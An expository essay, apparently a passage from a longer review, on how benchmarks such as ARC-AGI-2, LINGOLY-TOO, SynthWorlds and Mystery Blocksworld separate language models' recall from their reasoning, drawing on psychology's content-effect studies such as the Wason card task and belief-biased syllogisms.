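AlexNot, by Case and Danger, searches for short programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, without using a neural network. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. All of AlexNot's knowledge can be inspected, but Case and Danger wrote it in from their own understanding of the puzzles, so it would count under *P* in Chollet's formula.

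| System | Learned weights | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | None | Nothing; people wrote its pattern-matchers | 13.33% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One puzzle at a time | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC puzzles | 8% |
| Unnamed 2026 entry | 76 million | Trained from scratch; data unspecified | 35.69% |
| NVARC (2025) | 4 billion | General pretraining and generated puzzles | 24.03% |
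| Frieder's agents (2026) | 176 billion | General pretraining, then reinforcement learning | 87.22% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The last row shows the system from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which uses an open language model to write and test programs for each puzzle.

The most interesting row is for the 76-million-weight model, which Faisal mentions in a single sentence. It is about a fiftieth of the size of NVARC, but it scored higher on the public leaderboard than NVARC had on the private set a year earlier. A network this small can't store nearly as much world knowledge as a large language model, so broad world knowledge seems unnecessary for at least a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But "from scratch" means only that the weights were random when training began. If the model was then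 trained on millions of generated puzzles, it had a great deal of practice at ARC despite its limited world knowledge.

These scores set a lower limit on how many puzzles can be solved with little knowledge. They don't show that the rest need more, since a tiny network may lack the power to find a complicated rule. Two small systems, the Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's network, score about six times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, whereas *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found a typical drop of 2.5 to 3 times across all approaches. The leading models of late 2026 lose only a few points. Puzzles that combine several rules might favour systems that have practised more techniques, or they might just take more searching.

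The small systems support the claim that ARC is knowledge-light, so it is reasonable to rule out missing facts as the cause of a wrong answer. This doesn't contradict Chollet and colleagues' account of the leading models, because a model can still use what it has learned about ARC to solve a puzzle that is solvable from core knowledge alone. That possibility makes right answers harder to interpret than wrong ones.

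### Is human reasoning free of this limit?

ARC Prize (2025) contrasted people with models by claiming that "Human reasoning capability is not bound to knowledge". A month later, Chollet and colleagues made a weaker claim in the technical report, that human reasoning is not "similarly" bound, which is easier to defend.

Members of the public solve ARC puzzles without training, in a median time of 2.3 minutes. Their success on ARC-AGI-2 can't show that they reason well about problems their knowledge doesn't cover, because the set contains only puzzles that at least two testers solved. A puzzle that depended on an idea none of its testers had would have been dropped, so human knowledge covers every puzzle in the set.

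People probably also use more than core knowledge to solve these puzzles. Four-year-olds have the core knowledge priors, but probably few could solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Adults have something more, which could be reasoning ability that matures with age, or know-how from years of board games, jigsaws and school. Upbringing and schooling probably matter here, as they do for Raven's and Cattell's puzzles.

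People do evidently need far less practice at this particular kind of task than NVARC. A person who has never seen an ARC puzzle solves more than half of them on average, whereas NVARC solved a quarter after training on large numbers of generated puzzles. Whether that makes people more efficient by Chollet's formula depends on *P*, and on how much evolution and childhood had already contributed to their ability to solve the puzzles before the test.

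## Paired versions with the same logic and unfamiliar names

A paired design compares a model with itself, which avoids the question of what people and models each knew before the test. The tester writes two versions of a problem with the same solution steps, changing only what the model might recognise. If the model does worse on the unfamiliar version, something it recognised probably helped it with the familiar one.

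For the library question, one version might be about Agatha Christie and the other about Odile Marrant, an invented novelist. Both versions give the author's birth year as 1890, so a model that uses only the prompt should do equally well on them.

The size of the gap between the two scores is harder to interpret. Model A in the earlier example recalled 30% of the answers and scored 75% with the birth years supplied. With invented novelists it has nothing to recall, so it scores 64%, and the gap is 11 points. In general, if a model recalls a share *m* of the answers and would score *s* by reasoning alone,

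gap = [*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*] − *s* = *m*(1 − *s*)

For Model B, the better reasoner, *s* is 0.81. If B also recalled 30% of the answers, its gap would be only 6 points, because it could have worked out most of those answers anyway. A smaller gap in newer models may therefore mean that they reason better, even if they have memorised just as much.

A gap can also appear when a model recalls nothing. If unfamiliar names make the text slightly harder to follow, A's chance of getting each step right might drop from 0.80 to 0.73. That would lower its score from 64% to 53%, again a gap of 11 points. So the tester needs separate evidence that the unfamiliar names don't make the problem harder.

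### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well, but kept the general method of solving them. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 26, the solver adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so it writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 62, whereas in base 10 it would be 61.

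Another task used "ThonPy", an imaginary programming language that is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In a chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a sequence of opening moves was legal. (Moving a knight to f3, one of the commonest first moves, is illegal from this position.)

A model could fail these tasks by ignoring the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each task with a much easier question that tests whether the model has understood the rule. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, so the correct answer for 18 is 20.

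Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. They concluded that the models had some general ability at these tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

That seems fair for the models of 2023, but the gap doesn't show how much they relied on remembered facts, because the new rules also take away the benefit of practice. Most adults know by heart that 5 + 6 is 11, and they would be slower and less accurate in base 9, where the same sum is written 12. Wu and colleagues chose bases fairly close in difficulty to base 10, but people and models have had less practice with any other base.

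### Mystery Blocksworld

Renaming is a cleaner change because it keeps the rules the same. In Blocksworld, a standard planning task, a robot must stack blocks in a given order. *AlgoPilot* (2026) lists its four actions: the robot can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can move a block only if nothing is on top. Testers often write the task in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes.

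Mystery Blocksworld keeps all these requirements and changes but gives the actions unrelated names, such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, which never uses their meanings. But a language model may know from ordinary English that nobody can pick up a block from the bottom of a stack without disturbing the others, and the new names hide this clue. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) attributes the idea to 2023 work by Valmeekam and colleagues and describes it as a test of whether models use common sense to plan.

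*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used the same kind of disguise on tasks from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones. GPT-5, which came out a few months later, solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 disguised ones. That is a drop of about a quarter, but a model that depended entirely on familiar words could not have solved so many disguised tasks.

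Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was modest, but it wrote much more reasoning for the disguised tasks, which the scores alone don't show. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). With a lower limit, it would probably have run out of space more often, and its gap would have grown even though its reasoning was no worse. It also recognised four of the planning domains in its written reasoning, so earlier exposure may have helped it in those domains.

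The choice of new names also affects performance. The version in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaces "stack" with "act3" and "on" with "pred7", which have no meaning, unlike the misleading "attack" in Mystery Blocksworld. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compared several kinds of names in the rules of 35 games. Performance dropped most with ordinary dictionary words, less with placeholders such as "term1", and least with random strings, though the drop was mild overall. Some of the gap on Mystery Blocksworld may therefore come from misleading names rather than the loss of helpful ones.

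But random strings can themselves lower performance. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT did better with labels like "r1" than with strings of random letters, which it tended to read as separate letters rather than words.

Disguising a question can add a step to its solution. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrites the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one question as Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Average scores across its four kinds of task dropped by 41% to 49%. Some of that drop could be due to decoding, because a solver may have to turn the planets back into numbers before it can begin.

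### LINGOLY-TOO

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 variant of the GSM8K word problems, makes smaller changes. It puts new names and numbers into the same problems, so Ann's 12 apples might become Tom's 17. A model that repeats a memorised answer will get the new version wrong. This is a good way to detect memorised items, but it isn't meant to remove background knowledge, and a model can still use familiar patterns from other apple problems. Different numbers can also make the calculation easier or harder.

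Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that such lightly changed questions still resemble ones a model may have seen, so their benchmark, *LINGOLY-TOO*, disguises whole languages. It extends LINGOLY and uses 82 translation puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The puzzles require no training in linguistics, but a model that already knows Welsh can translate an undisguised Welsh sentence without using the examples.

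To remove this advantage, Khouja and colleagues replaced the letters of each language with other letters from the same language. They could not choose the replacements at random, because the solution often depends on how letters sound. For example, Turkish has a suffix meaning "without" whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it follows. It is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*.

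In Turkish, "ev" (house) becomes "evsiz" (homeless), and "su" (water) becomes "susuz" (waterless). The vowels e and i are pronounced with a similar mouth shape, as are o and u, which helps a solver see the pattern. A respelling can therefore swap one pair for another but can't split a pair. If e and i change places with o and u, "evsiz" becomes "ovsuz" and "susuz" becomes "sisiz", and the rule still works. If e became o but i became a, a solver could no longer use the sounds to find the pattern.

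Each problem needed its own respelling rules. In a Somali problem, *l* followed by *t* turns into *sh*, so the respelling leaves *t* and *sh* unchanged and swaps *l* only with similar sounds such as *r* and *w*. Khouja and colleagues also kept loanwords that help a solver get started, such as "bòkòsè" ("box") in a problem about Taa, a language of southern Africa. They replaced language names with "Language X" and removed cultural details that might identify the languages.

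The benchmark includes up to six respelled versions of each problem. It has 1,203 questions with 6,995 sub-questions, 1,005 of them in the original spelling. An answer has to match the key exactly, since a model can often get close just by copying a word from the examples.

The best score was about 59% with the original spelling and 48% after respelling. Khouja and colleagues also tested four models on five problems from the 2025 competition before the problems appeared online, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

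| | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the 82 problems | about 59% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking), 2025 problems | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 problems | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 problems | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high effort), 2025 problems | 10% | 8% |

Memorised answers cannot fully explain the gap, because it appears on unpublished problems. However, five problems are too few to compare the models with one another.

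GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled problems, at 48%. It scored 81% on the easiest level but no more than 31% on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% when it reasoned at length and 30% when it didn't, and o3-mini scored 31% with high effort and 13% with low effort. Each model has the same weights in both settings, so more reasoning evidently helps.

When Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question that GPT-5 did worst on, its score dropped to 29%. They interpret this as evidence of brittle reasoning. Some of the drop is expected, however, because the worst of seven attempts will be below the average for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

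### Is respelled text harder to read?

Khouja and colleagues tested the respelled problems on people, which few designers of such benchmarks do. They recruited 172 adults who spoke only English and had at least a first degree, and randomly gave each person one of six fairly easy problems, in either its original or respelled version. They first changed some of the vocabulary to keep participants from finding the answers online. Participants had up to 45 minutes.

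People scored 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. They were very unlikely to know languages such as Warlpiri or Kabyle, so the 5.7-point drop can't have much to do with recall. If respelling made no difference, the chance of such a result would be 4% according to one statistical test and 6% according to another. This is borderline evidence that respelling makes the problems somewhat harder. Participants with respelled problems also tended to spend less time on them, perhaps because the text looked stranger and they gave up sooner. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the same steps solved both versions, though one thought the respelled problems were marginally harder.

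It is hard to say how much of the models' gap this explains. Khouja and colleagues report two different drops for the models on the same six problems, from 45% to 37% in the main text and from 28% to 15% in an appendix, possibly because they averaged different sets of models. By either figure, the models lost more percentage points than people did. As a share of the original score, people lost 26%, while the models lost either less (about 19%) or more (about 46%). People's scores also had little room to fall, because guessing alone would earn about 9% on these problems. The experiment shows that the respelling may not be harmless, and Khouja and colleagues accept that the gap shouldn't be attributed solely to knowledge of the languages.

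Other results are better evidence that knowledge matters. Models lost 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 on the Italian one, far more than on average. At the two hardest levels, the loss was larger for languages with more speakers, which probably have more text in the training data. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if respelling only made the text harder.

A no-context test supports the same conclusion. Without the examples it needed, GPT-4o correctly answered 8% of the original sub-questions but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case, it used its own knowledge of Welsh to correctly translate "A doctor went to Wales" as "Aeth meddyg i Gymru".

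Khouja and colleagues also considered whether the new spellings break words into awkward tokens. They split both the original and the respelled words into single letters for Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model.

| How Aya read the words | Original spelling | Respelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

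Splitting the words into letters didn't raise either score, so Khouja and colleagues concluded that tokenization alone does not explain the gap. But the gap shrank considerably, mainly because the model did worse on the original spelling. Splitting a familiar word also disguises it, which makes it hard to tell whether the model lost its knowledge of the language or just its usual way of reading. The scores are too low for the experiment to settle much.

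### SynthWorlds

With SynthWorlds, a tester can check whether unfamiliar names make the text harder without recruiting people, because a model can be given all the documents it needs in both versions. Each of the two collections contains 6,290 documents with about 161,000 facts from Wikidata. In one, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg was born on 15 January 1935. In the other, the same page describes Yardley Raleth Quor, born on 15 January 1974. All dates move by 39 years, so parents are still older than their children.

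Gu and colleagues took several precautions to keep the invented-name documents from revealing their real subjects. They avoided names like "Torioka" for Tokyo, which still sounds Japanese, and left out measurements such as a height of 8,848 metres, which would identify Everest under any name. They had a language model write the invented-name documents before the real-name ones, because a model given the name Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data. They then told a model that the names were false, asked it to guess the real subject of each page, and discarded the pages it guessed correctly. They also checked 798 facts on 28 pages by hand and found no contradictions.

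Each collection has 1,200 questions, and each question requires combining facts from two to four pages. One asks what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. The solver first has to find the screenwriter, Harlan Ellison, and then the year, 1971. In the other task, the model starts on one page and has to reach another by following links, within 30 steps. This task has 1,000 routes, and the shortest path is typically about five links long.

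The table shows F1 scores for the questions and the percentage of routes completed for navigation.

| | GPT-5-mini: real names | Invented names | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Questions, repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
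| Questions, right documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| Navigation, links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| Navigation, links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |

Without documents, the models scored about 20 on the version with real names, using memory alone, and close to zero on the version with invented names. Changing the names therefore stopped the models from answering from memory.

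When Gu and colleagues supplied the right documents along with some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. Two smaller open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, did 9 and 10 points better with the invented names. Invented names can't make these questions much harder to reason about, because the models did at least as well with them once they had the facts. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory interferes with the models' use of information in the documents about real people and places.

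### Why searching once widened the gap

Search helped both models more with real names than with invented ones, even though memory is useless for the invented ones. A single search raised GPT-5-mini's score by 28 points with real names and 24 with invented ones, so the gap between the two versions grew by 4.0 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap grew by 1.3 points.

On average, the search's top five results included 56% of the necessary documents in the collection with real names and 45% in the one with invented names. This may be because GPT-5-mini, which the search software used to index both collections, handles familiar names better. A model can probably also make up for a missing document from memory when the names are real. If the search returns only Ellison's page, the model may recall that he wrote *The City on the Edge of Forever*, but it can't recall anything about an invented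 screenwriter.

Gu and colleagues then let the models alternate between reasoning and searching, so a model could first find the screenwriter's name and then use it in the next search. This raised the share of necessary documents that GPT-5-mini found in the invented-name collection to 52%. Its gap was 5.2 points smaller than without documents, and Gemini's was 10.3 points smaller.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean that a model has improved. For gpt-oss-20b, switching from one search to repeated searches narrowed the gap from 20.8 points to 12.3, but only because its score with real names fell from 41.0 to 30.7. Its score with invented names also fell, from 20.2 to 18.4. Gu and colleagues found that the gpt-oss models had trouble following the prompt's format.

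### Why a gap remained in navigation

Giving GPT-5-mini the page text barely changed its navigation success with real names but raised its success with invented names by 11 points. This narrowed the model's gap between real and invented names, but the gap stayed above 9 points for all six models that Gu and colleagues tested.

Unlike the supplied documents in the question task, page text doesn't give a model everything it could use, because the model sees only its current page and the target page, not the pages in between. With real names, it can predict what those pages contain. While heading for a page about the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and that its page would probably link to pages about Brussels, although the model had not yet visited any page that mentioned Belgium.

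When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, 48% of its steps mentioned something it had not yet come across. With page text, the figure fell to 35%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, page text lowered it from 60% to 15%. When the names are invented, a model has to explore to find out how places and people are connected, within the same limit of 30 steps.

### What a gap can mean

The Welsh translation and the route through Ghent both depend on recall, but recall replaces the reasoning being tested only in the Welsh problem. That problem is supposed to test whether a model can infer grammar from examples. GPT-4o's knowledge of Welsh let it skip the inference, so its correct answer provides little evidence of that ability. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium still has to choose a link, see where it leads and change course if necessary. Using that knowledge isn't cheating, and a tester who wants to know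 how well models navigate the actual web should probably let them use it.

The tester's purpose matters more than the size of the gap. A company planning to use a model on its internal documents should look at the score with invented names, since neither kind of recall will be available there. For a claim about reasoning ability in general, the tester has to find out what caused the gap:

| Possible cause | A way to check |
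|---|---|
| Recall replaces the inference | Ask the question without its premises |
| Recall helps with the inference | Supply the same facts in both versions |
| Search works less well for unfamiliar names | Supply the right documents directly |
| The disguise makes the text harder | Test people, or models that don't know the original |

More than one of these can contribute to the same gap. GPT-5-mini's 25-point gap in SynthWorlds with a single search probably came from weaker search as well as recall, and respelling may both make the text harder to process and stop the model from using its knowledge of the language.

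The paired score also helps explain failures on invented names, though only partly. Gu and colleagues warn that such a failure, on its own, could come from difficult steps or from missing knowledge. GPT-5-mini completed 31% of the invented-name routes when it could read the pages, and we can't tell from that figure alone why it failed on the rest. With real names it completed 52%, so at least a fifth of the routes were within its abilities when it could use what it knew, but not when the names were unfamiliar.

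Even then, the model may not have taken the same steps in both versions. The same solution is available in each by design, but a model that knows about Belgium can reach the answer with less exploration and fewer decisions. When it fails on the invented version, it may be attempting a longer chain of reasoning than it needed with the real names.

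## Whether reasoning changes when familiar content is removed

Paired designs depend on the assumption that two problems with the same logical form require the same reasoning. If that is false, a model can do worse on the unfamiliar version even if it recalled no answers in the familiar one and the new names are easy to read. Psychologists have tested this assumption on people since at least the 1920s. They call it a content effect when the subject matter changes how well someone reasons but the logical form is the same.

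### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason described a puzzle with four cards, which might show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is D and 7, because a D with no 3 behind it or a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. The 3 is irrelevant, since the rule allows other letters to have a 3. Most people choose D, but many also choose 3. Fewer than 10% of people find the right pair, according to Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Training helps, but mathematics students and academic mathematicians still scored under 50% in a study cited by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*.

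Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, gave students in Florida a version of the task about drinking. Each card had a bar customer's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose beer and 16, but none solved the abstract version.

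The cards in the two versions correspond one to one, but the tasks differ slightly. In the bar, the rule is in force and the student looks for people breaking it, whereas Wason's participants judge whether a rule is true. Some psychologists think people evolved a special ability to spot cheats. Others think people have more practice with rules about what someone must or may do. On either account, the shared form "if P, then Q" did not make the two problems equally hard.

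### Believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge the validity of syllogisms with believable or unbelievable conclusions. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument, averaged over three experiments. The examples come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

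| Argument | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All birds have feathers, and robins are birds, so robins have feathers | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects | 10% |

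The acceptance rate for invalid arguments with believable conclusions varied between experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues cite a rate of 90%. People did notice the logic, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments and 33 for valid ones, as if people checked the logic mainly when they doubted the conclusion.

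### Luria's interviews

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. In *Cognitive Development* (published in English in 1976), he describes telling them that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and never any others. When Luria pressed him, the man said only someone who had been there could answer.

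The same man also relied on his own experience when the subject was cotton, a familiar crop. Luria told him that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp. He then asked whether cotton could grow in England. The man replied that he had only been in the Kashgar country, and that it depended on the soil and the cold. Villagers with even a little schooling solved both kinds of problem easily.

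The man who gave the bear answer did make a deduction. He reasoned that only people who have been to a place can say what its bears are like, and that he could not say because he had not been there. A tester who marked his answer wrong would record a failure of deduction, when he had only declined to take a stranger's premise on trust. Schooling may therefore teach people to go along with made-up premises as much as it teaches them to deduce. Language models, by contrast, are trained on an enormous number of exam questions and almost always answer from the premises they are given.

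### The first results with language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that no model could have seen them, and gave them to both people and models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, both groups did better when the logical answer matched what they already believed. On Wason's task, both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models. As a group, the people did no better than chance on this task. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules.

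Content had no detectable effect on accuracy in the easiest task, which was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models mostly gave the logical answer (seas are smaller than puddles) even though it is false. Content seems to affect accuracy more when the logic is hard.

*Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* went further in 2023 by removing the meaning of relations. It used family-tree problems with rules such as "the sister of someone's mother is their aunt", and replaced words like "mother" with labels like "r1". ChatGPT and GPT-4 did much better with the ordinary words, even though the prompt stated every fact and rule they needed. Replacing people's names with labels like "e1" made little difference. This fits the SynthWorlds results, where invented names did no harm once a model had the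 right documents, because SynthWorlds keeps words like "mother". Mystery Blocksworld removes far more familiar content because it renames the actions and relations themselves.

### Has the effect shrunk?

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms such as "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats", which is valid if canines exist. They measured the content effect by averaging two differences in accuracy:

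content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

The score is 0 if belief makes no difference and 1 if belief determines every answer. The people in the 1983 experiments score 0.47 by this formula. Belief affected the models' answers less, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, though the people and the models were given different sets of syllogisms.

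| | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.014 |

The researchers also measured the average difference in a network's internal activity between answering "valid" and "invalid", and between answering "true" and "false". In the two main models these differences overlapped considerably, at 0.48 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Shifting a model's activity toward "true" while it judged an argument could change its verdict from invalid to valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. Written reasoning didn't significantly reduce the overlap, so it seems to let the models work around the confusion without removing it.

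Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, accuracy differed by 10.8 points between syllogisms where logic and belief agreed and those where they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for four strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 28 points for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next 80B, which is meant to reason at length.

That last result probably reflects how the syllogisms were labeled and the model's tendency to answer "invalid", rather than belief bias surviving long reasoning. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. This left so many valid "unbelievable" arguments that a program answering "invalid" every time would show a bias of 52 points. The Qwen model accepted only 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones, which alone would produce a difference of about 30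 points. By the same calculation, this tendency accounts for roughly 7 of the 10.8 points in the average.

Some studies found a persistent effect. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' written reasoning often justified the believable answer. However, they could write only 512 tokens, while reasoning models commonly use many thousands. *Semantic Deception* (2025) used unfamiliar symbol systems in which the symbols were sometimes real words with misleading meanings. This sharply lowered scores on very simple tasks, even for the two reasoning models among the four tested.

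Replacing familiar content with other familiar content can lower a model's accuracy more than removing it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the Blocksworld planning task with many sets of substitute names. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% and was lowest when the new names formed a coherent story, such as a legal case or a year of gardening. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the task as Blocksworld and translated them back, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. An unfamiliar version may therefore test how well a model ignores a misleading story or how well it recognises the original task.

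### Wason's cards again

Abe and colleagues' 2026 experiment appears to show a large effect that persists in reasoning models. They wrote 80 arbitrary rules and 80 rules about what someone must or must not do, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room". A model had to choose exactly the two necessary cards.

| | "Must" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
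| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 40% |

The lowest of these scores on arbitrary rules is well above the human figure, but the gaps range from 28 to 45 points. In the stronger models, most errors came from choosing an extra card. Qwen3-32B always chose the first necessary card and chose the second in 90% of the problems.

Some of those extra cards are defensible choices. In one problem, the rule is that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour. The cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green, and the official answer is the spiral and green. But the prompt doesn't specify that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other, so the triangle could have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule. In another problem, the rule begins "If a card does not show a musical note" and one card shows the word "Fast".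 Read literally, the rule applies to that card too, since "Fast" is not a musical note.

The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Qwen3-32B chose the unnecessary card matching the second half of an arbitrary rule in 5% to 10% of problems when the first half was affirmative, and in 30% to 55% when the first half was negative. Nobody would misread the "must" rules in this way, because a lamp that is off doesn't have a lit lamp on its back. Part of the gap therefore reflects an ambiguity in the wording of the arbitrary rules that the familiar ones don't have.

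The content effect in syllogisms has therefore almost disappeared in strong models that reason at length. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, held a 2026 contest on the problem in 12 languages, and its organisers wrote beforehand that there was still no effective solution. That looks too pessimistic for English syllogisms. The evidence is weaker for other tasks, and none of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

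### Should a good reasoner ignore content?

One view is that validity depends on form alone, so anyone who has grasped a form of argument should be able to apply it to beer, bears or the letter D. On this view, a model that solves only the bar version has learned something narrower than the rule, and its drop on the abstract version is a reasoning failure. *Semantic Deception* takes roughly this position and concludes that people are too quick to credit language models with reasoning. A practical argument for this view is that people most need sound reasoning when an argument leads to a conclusion they don't expect, which is also when their beliefs mislead them.

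The opposing view is that reasoning normally depends on knowledge, and its best-known evidence comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master correctly placed about 16 pieces, a good amateur 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three placed only a few correctly, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage. The master's advantage in real positions evidently came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general.

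Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build early expert systems, drew a similar lesson from software. One of his programs, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, using rules that chemists supplied. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that such programs get their power mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from their method of inference. If human experts work the same way, a test without familiar content measures an unusual skill, as a test of random chess positions would.

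Defenders of content-free reasoning can reply that Chase and Simon measured memory rather than reasoning. Remembering a position helps a player find a good move, but finding the move is a separate task. Defenders can also point out that expert systems such as DENDRAL were notoriously useless outside their specialities, and that a general ability to reason is supposed to handle problems where specialist knowledge is missing.

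Those who think reasoning depends on knowledge can reply that ignoring content has disadvantages too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may be a sensible adaptation, because most of the situations people meet, and most of the text that models learn from, are believable. If someone argues that robins lack feathers, for example, it's usually safer to assume that a premise is false than to accept the conclusion.

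In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5. In textbook logic it does, because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Hardly anyone would accept this inference in conversation, but the reasoning models nearly always did. On inferences where textbook logic and everyday judgement differ, ordinary models that wrote out their steps were often closer to everyday judgement than reasoning models built from the same base.

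Asking "does it follow?" arguably invites the textbook answer, but the two gpt-oss models still gave it about half the time when told to answer as people naturally would. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the literature on logic and language rather than surveying people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that training on formal problems teaches models a way of reasoning that they then apply where it doesn't belong.

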